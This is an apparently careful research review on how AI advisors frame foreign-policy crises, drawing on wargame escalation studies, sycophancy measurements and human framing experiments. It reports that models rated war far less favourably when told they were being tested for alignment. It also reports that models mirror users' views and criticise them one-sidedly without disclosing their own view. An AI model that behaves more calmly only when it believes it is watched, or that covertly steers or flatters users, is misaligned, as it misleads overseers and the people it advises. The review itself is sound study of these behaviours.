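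A fixed list of options can hide moderate advice. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, and models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the nuclear topics, the alternatives the models wrote tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Two reviewers compared the 40 alternatives with the models' original answers and found that most were similar. Eight of the rest moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. An Arden official who asks an open question might be told to "offer talks, but move a brigade closer", whereas a model given a fixed list would have to choose one or the other.

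### Small changes to the prompt

Which state a model advised affected its recommendation more than added warnings did. In the nuclear benchmark, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. For GLM, the figures were 55 percent for North Korea and 13 percent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and models did reason from national policies. For example, about a quarter of the answers for China in the follow-up sample mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

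Jensen and colleagues also added two sentences, one describing the situation as a threat to the state's survival and one raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possibility. This increased nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no reliable change for the other five models. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the increase could come from either one.

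In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) simulated the Greenland dispute with eight models. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its original level.

The language of the prompt can affect a model's recommendation more than any of these sentences. When a state in Touchent's game was losing badly, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a launch in 90 percent of English runs and 43 percent of Japanese ones. The nuclear benchmark is entirely in English, so its rates may not hold for an official who asks in another language.

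Telling a model that it is being tested has an even broader effect. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to play a leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half of them began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 26.8 to almost zero.

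The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. This was mainly because success and domestic support lost influence; the change in the weight on civilian deaths was too small to distinguish from zero. Chupilkin collected scores without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the models' language softened as much as their choices. The results do suggest that a safety test may record calmer advice than an official would receive if the models are told it is a test.

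### People and GPT-4 in the same crisis

In one exercise, the model was clearly more cautious than the human players. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a wargame that George Mason University held in December 2023 about a disabled American destroyer near Taiwan. Nine people, most of them former US officials, played a committee of deputies from the National Security Council, which advises the president. GPT-4 played the same nine roles separately. University staff played China against each committee for three turns.

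The human committee escalated from the start. It authorised lethal force, if necessary, to reach the ship, launched a cyber operation against Chinese jamming, and prepared to escort merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 told the fleet to act only in self-defence and to keep channels open for de-escalation. It later recommended limited sanctions, cyber defence and more diplomacy. China backed down when it faced the human committee, but invaded the Taiwanese-controlled islands of Kinmen and Matsu when it faced GPT-4. The staff playing China said afterwards that the human committee had seemed more willing to fight.

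GPT-4's calm wording here mostly matched its choices, except in the last turn, when it recommended higher readiness and preparation for a rapid military response as Chinese forces gathered near the two islands. The people had decided that the islands were indefensible and did not authorise force to protect them. Their stated priorities are just as hard to reconcile with their actions. They moved "peacefully resolve the crisis" up their list of goals while imposing massive sanctions and warning that they would treat an attack on a satellite as an act of war.

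This was a single game with a model that is now several generations old. The players on the Chinese side were Americans, and they were not fully separated from the human committee's discussions, so they may have judged the committee's resolve partly from what they overheard. GPT-4 also left many of its questionnaires incomplete. The result is not a general rule, since Jensen and colleagues cite another US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

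In a later George Mason exercise, ChatGPT paired coercive moves with gentle language. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a five-turn Arctic crisis in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 military representatives from NATO countries. ChatGPT sent armed coast guard vessels and declared restricted naval zones, and it justified these moves as protecting civilian research or enforcing maritime safety. It stayed below open conflict throughout, but its instructions explicitly penalized escalation. The humanitarian language was also part of the role, since it was aimed at Russia's opponents.

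### How far instructions change the choice

A short instruction can make a model escalate much less. Elbaum and Panter reran Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model they picked because they expected it to escalate easily. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
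|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | not given | 8% |
| Have the model write about balancing its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Have the model write about de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57% |
| Make the model's word choice almost deterministic | 3.33 | 48% |

The de-escalation instruction comes closest here to an experiment on the frame itself. It made the model write in a stability frame before choosing, and its choices became less escalatory. Having the model only read similar ideas had much less effect. Even when the model wrote about de-escalation every day, tensions rose over the 14 days, though more slowly. Elbaum and Panter tested one small model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a lower score could mean that the nations managed the crisis better or that they gave way.

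Asking a model to think harder is not enough by itself. Touchent told Claude Sonnet to write all its analysis in English but did not suggest what to consider, and this more than doubled the model's launch rate for the winning state.

The tone of a model's answer is therefore a poor guide to how forceful its advice is. In the border case, a model could tell the Arden official to send reinforcements "so that neither side miscalculates". Suppose the official then sent the troops and described the crisis in a memo as a shared risk. A researcher who coded only the memo would record a shift towards stability, while one who coded only the decision would record an escalation. To separate the two effects, one set of coders must judge the explanation with the recommendation removed, and another must judge the recommendation alone. An experiment can then give two groups of users advice with the same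 stability frame, recommending a hotline call to one group and reinforcements to the other.

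## Does the advisor bring its own frame or return the user's?

In most of the crisis simulations, the models worked from a briefing and a list of options, with no user who already had an opinion. An official who consults a model usually has one, and it shows in how they word the question. When seeking advice about the valley, one official might ask, "How do we punish Belmar for this?" and another, "How do we keep this from spreading?" A model that talks about stability when given no frame may not do so for both officials.

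If the model uses the same frame for every user, a hawkish official and a dovish one will read similar accounts. If those accounts influence them at all, their views should move closer together. If the model mirrors each user's frame instead, it gives the hawk a case for firmness and the dove a case for restraint, and both become more certain of their views.

In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns that AI may mirror heads of state and amplify their biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". A president can discount a loyal aide's agreement with a pet theory, but the same agreement from an AI looks like an independent opinion.

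Mirroring is a kind of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic research that found sycophancy to be widespread among AI assistants and attributed it partly to human raters, who tend to prefer agreeable answers. Raters who like both a measured tone and agreement would train a model towards both, so the two predictions could each be partly right.

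### Own influence and ask influence

Pradhan and colleagues measured how much a model brings its own frame and how much it returns the user's. They used 220 questions, each with two opposing answers and no correct one. There were 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B.

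The researchers asked each model each question in four conditions, each in a fresh conversation. In the forced-choice condition, the model had to pick a side, which the researchers treated as its own position. In the advocacy condition, it had to argue for a given side. In the hypothetical condition, the user said someone had asked them the question, for example whether it is acceptable to stand up as soon as a plane lands. The user leaned towards one answer and wanted help thinking it through. In the advice condition, the user was in the situation themselves, for example on a plane that had just landed, and again leaned towards one answer.

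Two other models scored each reply from −4 to 4. A positive score means the reply backs the side the model chose when forced to choose. Each question has two scores, *a* for the reply to a user who leans towards the model's side and *b* for the reply to a user who leans against it.

own influence = (a + b) / 2

ask influence = (a − b) / 2

One question was whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. Sonnet's own position was that it is. Its reply to a user who agreed scored 1.5. Its reply to a user who disagreed called a blanket "not acceptable" probably too absolute, and scored 2.0. Own influence is therefore (1.5 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.75, and ask influence is (1.5 − 2.0) / 2 = −0.25. Both users got much the same advice, though the reply to the one who disagreed argued Sonnet's position slightly more strongly. A model that fully supported each user's view would score 4 and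 −4, for an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. A model that always argued its own position at full strength would have an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0, and one that hedged with both users would be near zero on both measures.

In the advocacy condition, all six models returned the user's frame almost perfectly, with an average ask influence of 3.87. In the hypothetical condition, the models differed from one another, as the public-policy results show. The two middle columns show the average pair of scores, calculated by adding and subtracting the two measures.

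| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Reply to a user who agrees with the model | Reply to a user who disagrees | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 2.93 | 0.11 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
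| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly followed the user, while Sonnet and Muse mostly abstained. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, which is accurate on some questions but too strong overall. Grok rejected mass cancellation of student debt at full strength whichever way the user leaned. But its average reply to a user who disagreed was roughly neutral, so across the 50 questions the user's position influenced its replies about as much as its own did.

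Muse and Sonnet both abstained, but when they had to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4 percent. Abstaining therefore hid many strong positions in Muse but few in Sonnet.

Ministral, the model that mirrors users most closely, also has positions of its own. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and it identified Ministral's own side on policy questions with 88 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 percent. When they pushed the internal activity of Ministral and Qwen away from each model's own side, the replies reversed. A model that mirrors its users can therefore still have a position, and a retrained version of the same product could show users more of it.

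The models also pushed their own views more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy ones. A question about the valley could read as a policy question ("Which deployment best secures the border?") or a moral one ("Is it right to shell forty soldiers whose government has offered talks?"). The same model might accept an official's view on the deployment but resist it on the shelling.

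### Criticism without disclosure

Across all five subjects in the hypothetical condition, 46 percent of replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16 percent when the user leaned toward it. If the models were just testing whatever users believed, the two rates would be about equal. In 85 percent of the critical replies, the model never stated a view as its own.

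That figure includes some fairly open disagreement. Grok stated a view as its own in only 1 percent of its critical replies, but users can easily tell that a reply beginning with "No" disagrees with them. They are more likely to miss the influence of a reply that offers to pressure-test their view and then finds more wrong with one side than the other. Sonnet often wrote this way, though it also disclosed a view in 42 percent of its critical replies, far more often than any other model.

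In the advice condition, where the decision was the user's own, ask influence fell by half a point on average and own influence stayed the same. Officials with a real decision to make might therefore see a little less mirroring than the table suggests. However, Pradhan and colleagues measured only the advisors' answers and didn't test whether reading them changed anyone's mind. Each condition also used a single English template and one message, in which the user always said which way they leaned.

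### Mirroring a user who hasn't taken a side

People can reveal their views without stating them. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news events in US policy, including diplomacy. Each event contained evidence for a left-leaning and a right-leaning position. The researchers added a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, both, or neither, and had three judging models score how far the commentary moved along the left–right scale.

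The models that yielded most to users' opinions were not necessarily the ones that yielded most to their identities. A model could pass a test like Pradhan and colleagues', which relies on stated leans, and still tailor its answers to what it knows about the person. However, the identity cues were strong. One profile described the user's group as older and Republican-aligned, which gives a model more information than "artillery officer" would.

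Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona of their own. The persona changed the models' starting positions but had limited effect on how far they shifted towards the user. If a foreign ministry instructed its advisor to favour restraint, every answer might likewise become somewhat more dovish, while the gap between the answers given to hawks and to doves stayed about as wide as before.

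ChatGPT was more reserved when people asked it whom to vote for. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a research centre at Princeton, describes an audit in which 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions just before the 2026 midterms, with memory of past conversations switched on and off. Only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers endorsed a candidate outright, according to a Nieman Lab item of the same title (Tameez, 2026). By contrast, GPT-5.6 Terra withheld a verdict in only 5 percent of its policy replies to Pradhan and colleagues. Endorsing a candidate may be more sensitive than taking a side on a policy, and the auditors did not tell ChatGPT the participants' stated politics. Reticence about elections is therefore weak evidence that a model will be reticent about a border clash.

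AI advice can clearly mirror people's views without making those views more extreme. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered participants and favored their initial leanings, yet on average its advice moved them away from those leanings. Most of the experts they surveyed had predicted otherwise. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect, but Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the information in the advice generally mattered more than the sycophancy.

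A hawk probably already knows the case for reinforcements and may learn more from one new objection than from hearing familiar reasons again. This is a serious problem for the simple version of Yarhi-Milo's prediction. But the decisions came from economics and the social sciences, and Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic systems made people less inclined to help others.

### The same odds in other words

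Wording can also change a model's advice when the user expresses no opinion. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in which somebody is considering a risky medical, financial, career or legal step. They gave the odds as either the chance of success or the chance of not succeeding, and seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

Switching between the two wordings changed the answer in 32.4 percent of matched cases, but it turned a yes into a no, or the reverse, in only 0.63 percent. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain". In 1,301 of the 2,153 changes, the answer went from "uncertain" when the question mentioned success to "no" when it mentioned failure. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often, in 63 percent of cases, compared with 22 to 33 percent for the other six models. Random variation can't explain most of this,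 because in a smaller test with three of the models, repeated answers to one wording differed far less than answers to the two wordings. In that test, first converting the odds to a standard form cut the changes from 34.2 to 6.7 percent.

None of the scenarios was military. If the pattern carries over, a model may answer "uncertain" to an official who mentions a 40 percent chance that reinforcements end the shooting, and "no" to one who describes the same odds as a 60 percent chance that they fail. The wording affected the models' risk ratings most when success was least likely, so it would matter most for plans that are unlikely to work.

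Loss wording can also make a model more likely to take risks. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) had six mostly older models choose between keeping a third of something for certain and gambling on all or nothing. Given only a short description, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the description was worded in terms of losses rather than gains. Letting them read two cards of further detail narrowed the gap in every model. But most of those details counted against the gamble, so they may have made the safe option more attractive regardless of the wording.

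Loss wording can push a model toward caution or toward action, depending on which option the user describes as a loss. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the loss is the failure of a risky step, which makes acting look worse, while in Chandramouli and Gernand's, the safe option is a certain loss, which makes caution look worse. So a dove who writes that reinforcements may fail could push a model toward caution, and a hawk who writes that waiting means giving up the land for good could push the same model toward action. In Payne's border dispute, too, models leaned more toward sending troops when their own state stood to lose territory.

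A single added fact might have a similar effect. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) describes an experiment that changes only the foreign power said to support a policy. Gemini applied large penalties even in an economic scenario. An official who mentions that a rival power welcomes Belmar's offer of talks might get a less favorable assessment of the offer than a colleague who leaves this out.

### A hawk and a dove ask about the valley

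The advice an official gets could depend as much on which model the ministry bought as on whether the official is a hawk or a dove. Suppose each model favors talks and its policy averages hold for the border incident. With Ministral, the dove gets a strong case for talks (3.3 on the four-point scale) and the hawk gets a strong case for reinforcements (2.7). With Grok, the dove gets nearly as strong a case for talks, but the hawk gets a roughly balanced reply. With Sonnet, both usually get considerations without a verdict.

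These scores measure a model's positions, but its framing can follow a different pattern. The language of stability can support either reinforcements or a pullback, so a model could use it with both officials while mirroring each one's preference. The two might then write similar memos while disagreeing more firmly about what to do. A model could also accept the hawk's account of Belmar's motives and still recommend talks. Researchers would have to calculate own influence and ask influence separately for the frame and the recommendation to tell these cases apart.

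The average push also depends on who is asking. If a share q of users already agrees with the model, the average score of its replies is

own influence + (2q − 1) × ask influence

With equal numbers of hawks and doves, the second term is zero, leaving only own influence, which is 0.31 or less for every model but Grok. If three quarters of the officials are hawks, q is 0.25 and Ministral's average becomes 0.30 − 0.5 × 3.04 = −1.22. Ministral would then, on average, argue for reinforcements, even though it would choose talks if it had to decide. Grok's average with the same officials would be 0.82, still in favour of talks.

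## Does wording alone change how people choose in a conflict?

An advisor's framing can change a decision only if people respond to wording, and researchers had been testing whether they do for decades before people could ask chatbots for advice. Many used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Renaming the game doesn't change these payoffs, so a purely self-interested player should ignore the name.

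### One game, two names

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published the best-known test in 2004. They had 48 male Stanford students and 40 Israeli pilot trainees play seven rounds of the game. Half of each group heard it called the Community Game and half the Wall Street Game (in Hebrew, the Kommuna Game and the Bursa Game). According to *Paper - The name of the game* (2012), a blog summary of the study, first-round cooperation in both groups was about 30 to 40 percentage points higher, or more, under the community name. Cooperation fell in later rounds but stayed higher under that name.

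Residential assistants at Stanford and flight instructors in Israel who knew the players rated how likely each one was to cooperate, but their ratings did not predict what the players did. Even when the researchers drew attention to the game's name, the raters underestimated its effect, expecting a difference of only 15 to 20 points. Colleagues might similarly attribute an official's cautious memo to the official's character when the wording of a briefing influenced it more.

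But with only about 24 students per name, the margin of error on a difference in cooperation is up to 28 points either way, so the true effect could be well below 30 points. Repeated rounds also make the result harder to interpret, because a player who cares only about money may cooperate early to keep the partner cooperating.

*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes a 1974 experiment in which players cooperated more when the game represented "international negotiations" than when it represented "economic bargaining".

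### Preferences or beliefs?

A friendly name for a game might change players' preferences, by making them care more about each other, or only their beliefs, by making them expect more cooperation from the other player. Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson, Johanna Mollerstrom and Sara Munkhammar tried to separate these two effects in a 2012 paper that is also a chapter of Mollerstrom's *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2013).

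Their first experiment had 448 students in Stockholm make a single choice for real money. Each student saw these payoffs, in Swedish kronor:

| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 5 |
| Defect | 80 | 20 |

When two students played each other, 44.9 percent cooperated in the Community Game and 26.4 percent in the Stock Market Game. In another version, a computer chose for the partner, who still received money but knew nothing about the game. The computer cooperated as often as real players had under the same name. In this version, 28.7 percent of students cooperated in the Community Game and 26.8 percent in the Stock Market Game, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the community name simply made people kinder, it should have increased cooperation with this partner too.

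People might cooperate in a game called a "community" because they want to look good. Mollerstrom and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with 137 students, by letting the passive partner see the game and the student's choice. The name still had no detectable effect. In a third experiment, with 272 students, one player moved first and the other stated a reply to each possible move. The second player didn't have to guess the first player's move, so the name should affect the replies if it works through preferences, but not if it works through beliefs about what the other player will do. The researchers found no effect on either player.

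The arithmetic shows why expectations matter to some players and not to others. Let p be the chance that the partner cooperates. For a player who cares only about money, the expected payoffs are

cooperate: 50p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 45p

defect: 80p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 60p

Defecting is better by 15 + 15p, which is positive for every p. A name that makes the partner seem more trustworthy gives this player no reason to cooperate and slightly raises the advantage of defecting.

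Now suppose a player dislikes exploiting others, so that each krona earned beyond the partner's total feels like a loss of 0.6 kronor. Defecting against a cooperator leaves this player 75 kronor ahead, so that outcome is worth 80 − 0.6 × 75 = 35. The expected value of defecting becomes 35p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 15p, and cooperating is better whenever p is above 50 percent.

| Chance that the partner cooperates | Cooperate | Defect, caring only about money | Defect, disliking exploitation |
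|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23 | 44 | 26 |
| 60% | 32 | 56 | 29 |

For the second player, the dilemma has become a coordination game, in which the best choice is to do what the partner does. If the game's name raises the player's estimate of the chance that the partner will cooperate from 40 to 60 percent, it changes the player's best choice without changing what the player values.

This simple version doesn't quite fit the Stockholm data. A player who cared only about the odds should have responded to a computer that cooperated more often in the Community Game, if the player expected it to. Mollerstrom and colleagues prefer a model in which people are generous only towards partners they believe to be generous themselves. When a computer makes the choice, players can't infer from cooperation that their partner is generous. But the students never learned how often the computer would cooperate,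 so they may just have expected it to cooperate less.

The two accounts of the valley differ in how they portray the other side's character. An Arden official who would gladly pull back if Belmar did the same is in a coordination game, and an account that describes both governments as frightened makes Belmar seem more likely to reciprocate. But if the official wants the valley whatever Belmar does, that account gives no reason to pull back. The choice of account should also matter less if Belmar withdraws first and Arden's drones can confirm it, because the official can then respond to what Belmar did instead of guessing.

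These games differ from private advice, however, because students who played each other had both heard the name of the game, whereas an AI advisor's framing may reach only one government. None of the three experiments included the closest match, a partner who makes a real choice but hasn't heard the name.

### How far the beliefs explanation holds

The third experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. It used only students from the Stockholm School of Economics, where the ordinary name effect had been 14 points and only borderline significant. With about 68 first movers under each name, the margin of error is up to 17 points, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one it was designed to eliminate. It also took place in 2009, and the researchers acknowledge that the financial crisis may have changed what "stock market" suggested to students. The comparison with the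 computer is more convincing because students got the versions at random.

Later work supports a role for beliefs but makes the effects of a game's name seem less predictable. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players in a repeated game contributed more when it was called the Wall Street Game than when it was called the Community Game. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected of each other. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed framing effects and finds that both preferences and beliefs helped predict cooperation.

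A dictator game offers another test, because one person divides the money and doesn't need to predict anyone's response. *Investigating Dishonesty* reviews two such studies. Labels made no difference in one, but describing the choice as a tax changed people's decisions in the other, apparently because it reminded Americans of their party's norms. So wording may also affect what people want, at least when it brings a political identity to mind.

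Cooperative vocabulary does not always produce cooperation. Mollerstrom mentions one experiment in which a community label failed to help because the participants had a low opinion of their community. The phrase "coordination with Belmar" may likewise make one official think of a workable deal and another think of a history of broken promises.

Payoffs can affect cooperation more than names do. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2016), Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini changed only the reward for mutual cooperation, and cooperation ranged from 23 to 60 percent. That 37-point difference is twice the effect of the name in Stockholm. Players' beliefs about the cooperation rate were close to the actual rate, so a higher reward seems to have also made partners look more reliable.

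### Gains and losses in foreign policy

Foreign-policy researchers have paid more attention to gains and losses than to names. The same settlement can be described as keeping two of a valley's six villages or as giving up the other four, and prospect theory predicts that the second description will make a risky counter-attack more appealing. In a territorial dispute, both governments can feel that they are losing, because Arden may compare any deal with the border before the incursion while Belmar compares it with the ground its soldiers now hold. An advisor who describes a mutual pullback to each government as a sacrifice for peace could therefore make both more willing to take risks.

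Historical cases are a poor test of whether wording alone changes people's choices. The political scientist Rose McDermott used prospect theory to explain why President Jimmy Carter approved the risky attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980. But Carter was in trouble at the time, which could explain the gamble whatever words his advisors chose. Mintz and Redd (2003), in *Framing Effects in International Relations*, analyze cases from the Cold War, the Persian Gulf War and the "war on terrorism", and conclude that leaders use framing to shape policy debates and national-security choices. Their cases can't separate the influence of a frame from that of the person promoting it or the events behind it. They also distinguish between loss and gain frames, counterframing, and framing by a third party. An AI advisor would usually be a third party, outside the cabinet and with no stake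 in the outcome.

Randomized experiments can test whether wording alone changes choices, and large studies have replicated the basic finding about gain and loss wording. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at about half its original size. That smaller figure is the better starting point for planning a new study.

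The evidence is mixed on Mandel's objection that people read "200" as "at least 200". Mandel found that the framing effect vanished when the text said "exactly 200", but Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson still found the effect in their own version with "exactly". The objection therefore doesn't overturn the classic result, but it is harder to dismiss in a crisis, where the numbers are usually vague. If an advisor writes that a pullback "will keep two villages", an official could reasonably expect to keep at least two, whereas "will lose four" may suggest a loss of at least four. Two officials who choose differently would then disagree about the likely outcome as well as about how it feels. Asking each of them afterwards how many villages they expected Arden to keep would help distinguish these explanations.

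### Officials compared with the public

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, but the evidence doesn't suggest that experienced officials are immune. Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to elected politicians in several countries and reported in 2018 that gain and loss wording strongly affected their choices about risk. Across the tasks, the politicians showed common biases at least as much as other people did.

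The political scientist Joshua Kertzer looked at the question more broadly by collecting experiments on both ordinary people and elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared 162 treatment effects, and the two groups responded differently in only 19 of them (12 percent) after correcting for the number of tests. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) rechecked the results in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*.

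A shared response is less informative if hardly anybody responded to the treatment in the first place. Guntermann and Lenz dropped 23 effects that were placebos, manipulation checks or not about politics, and combined similar ones. They then found only 28 significant effects among the public and 30 among elites. (They describe these as 28 and 30 out of 139, but their charts appear to use the 90 effects left after combining, which would make the rates about a third instead of a fifth.)

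| Effects compared | Share in which elites and the public differ |
|---|---|
| All 162 in the original analysis | 12% |
| The 90 left after exclusions and combining | 23% |
| The 28 with a significant effect on the public | 43% |
| The 30 with a significant effect on elites | 63% |

The last row probably overstates the difference. Elite samples are often small, and in a small sample an effect has to look large to reach statistical significance. Selecting significant effects therefore picks out some in which chance exaggerated the elites' response, which also exaggerates the gap between elites and the public. The results suggest that officials and the public often respond alike, but that we can't predict from experiments on the public how officials will respond to a frame that has an effect.

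Kertzer also compared opinions, using 1,504 matched foreign-policy questions that leaders and the public answered in surveys between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across years, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after Kertzer adjusted for demographic differences. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes Kertzer's conclusion that many of the gaps come from who elites are rather than what they know. In a study of AI advice, comparing officers with members of the public of similar age, sex and education would therefore be more informative than comparing them with a random sample.

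### What makes a frame weaker

The most useful summary of research on political framing is *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), which combined 138 experiments. Framing had medium-sized effects on political attitudes and emotions, small effects in more realistic studies where people saw competing frames, and negligible effects on behavior.

That last result seems to conflict with the Community Game, where the name changed what people did with real money. The two situations differ in how much people already know. Players in a laboratory game know nothing about their partner, so even a name is useful evidence about what to expect, while citizens deciding whether to vote or donate already have habits, opinions and competing uses for their time. A border crisis is somewhere in between, because an official may know a great deal about Belmar's army but have almost no evidence about what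 its government intends this week.

Competing frames weaken each other, and repeating a frame isn't enough to make it prevail. In experiments reported in 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people different mixes of strong and weak arguments about issues such as a hate group's right to hold a rally. A strong frame influenced opinion more than a weak one, even when people saw the weak one more often, and two strong opposing frames pushed opinion towards the middle. If the Arden official's file already includes a well-argued memo on deterrence, a chatbot's stability frame should have less effect than it would on its own. A persuasive account of Belmar as frightened could still outweigh several routine warnings about appearing weak.

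Talking to people who disagree can also eliminate a framing effect. In a 2003 study, Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had participants read an article that framed campaign-finance reform as a matter of either free speech or special interests. Discussion eliminated the framing effect in groups whose members had read different articles, but not in groups whose members had all read the same one. A committee is therefore a poor safeguard if every member prepared with the same model and got the same account of the crisis. It works better when some members have used another source or no source at all.

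Expertise protects people from framing less reliably than they might expect. Experts often hold firm views, which make them harder to sway, but knowledge also helps a reader understand why a consideration matters. Once Druckman and Nelson accounted for prior opinions, better-informed people were, if anything, more open to a frame. A general with settled beliefs about Belmar may dismiss the spiral account, while an equally senior officer who has studied accidental wars and has no fixed view of Belmar may find it very persuasive.

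### How large an effect to look for

These results suggest that if a frame affects users of an AI advisor as it does newspaper readers, a well-designed study could find a moderate change in how they describe a conflict immediately after reading the advice. The change in their choices should be smaller. The 18-point effect in Stockholm is a reasonable upper estimate for choices, because the players had little other information and chose right away. In a detailed crisis, with facts to weigh and other advice to read, 3 to 10 points seems more realistic, and the effect could be zero. That range is a judgment, since no experiment here measured it directly.

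Detecting a small effect takes a large study. Suppose about half the participants would choose the hotline anyway, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance level. Each group then needs about 3.92 / d² people, where d is the difference as a proportion.

| True difference in choices | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
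| 20 points | 98 |
| 10 points | 392 |
| 5 points | 1,568 |
| 3 points | 4,356 |

Comparing two real advisors would dilute the effect further, since both may use the frame some of the time. Suppose reading a stability frame makes people 10 percentage points more likely to choose the hotline. If one model uses it in 90 percent of its replies and the other in 40 percent, the expected difference between their users is only (0.9 − 0.4) × 10 = 5 points. Because the effect is half as large, the study needs four times as many people. Writing the advice by hand, so that one group always gets the frame and the other never does, avoids this problem, but the results are less representative of ordinary use.

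Officials are the hardest group to study because so few are available. An experiment with 50 officers, 25 in each group, could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 points, more than twice the effect of the name in Stockholm. Finding no significant difference would therefore be almost no evidence against a 5-point shift. Having each officer judge many different crises, with the frame assigned at random each time, would allow the same 50 people to reveal smaller differences, provided that reading one frame doesn't affect how they judge the next case.

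## Does an AI's framing change people's views when the facts stay the same?

AI-written text can shift people's stated views a little by changing the emphasis without adding new facts. A model's unprompted framing seems to have a smaller effect than a slant researchers ask for, but only one of the experiments below tested unprompted framing. Most of this evidence is harder to interpret than the studies of game names, because when a model changes its emphasis, it often also changes which facts it mentions and what it recommends.

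### One set of search results, two summaries

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, came closest to holding the facts constant. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. For each topic, everyone saw the same 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. About four fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word summary. GPT-4o had written it from those same results, with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The summary therefore added nothing to the page except emphasis. (Some of the claims were false, so the experiment fixed what people could read, which is not quite the same as fixing the facts.)

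The table shows how far each summary moved people towards its own side, compared with people who saw no summary. All three measures used six-point scales.

| Measure | Benefits-only summary | Harms-only summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Support for a related policy | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

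The shifts in attitude are about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Research on political framing finds that attitudes move more than behavior does. The results in the benefits column fit that pattern, but in the harms column, warnings shifted intentions and policy views almost as much as attitudes. However, when Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of summary directly, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

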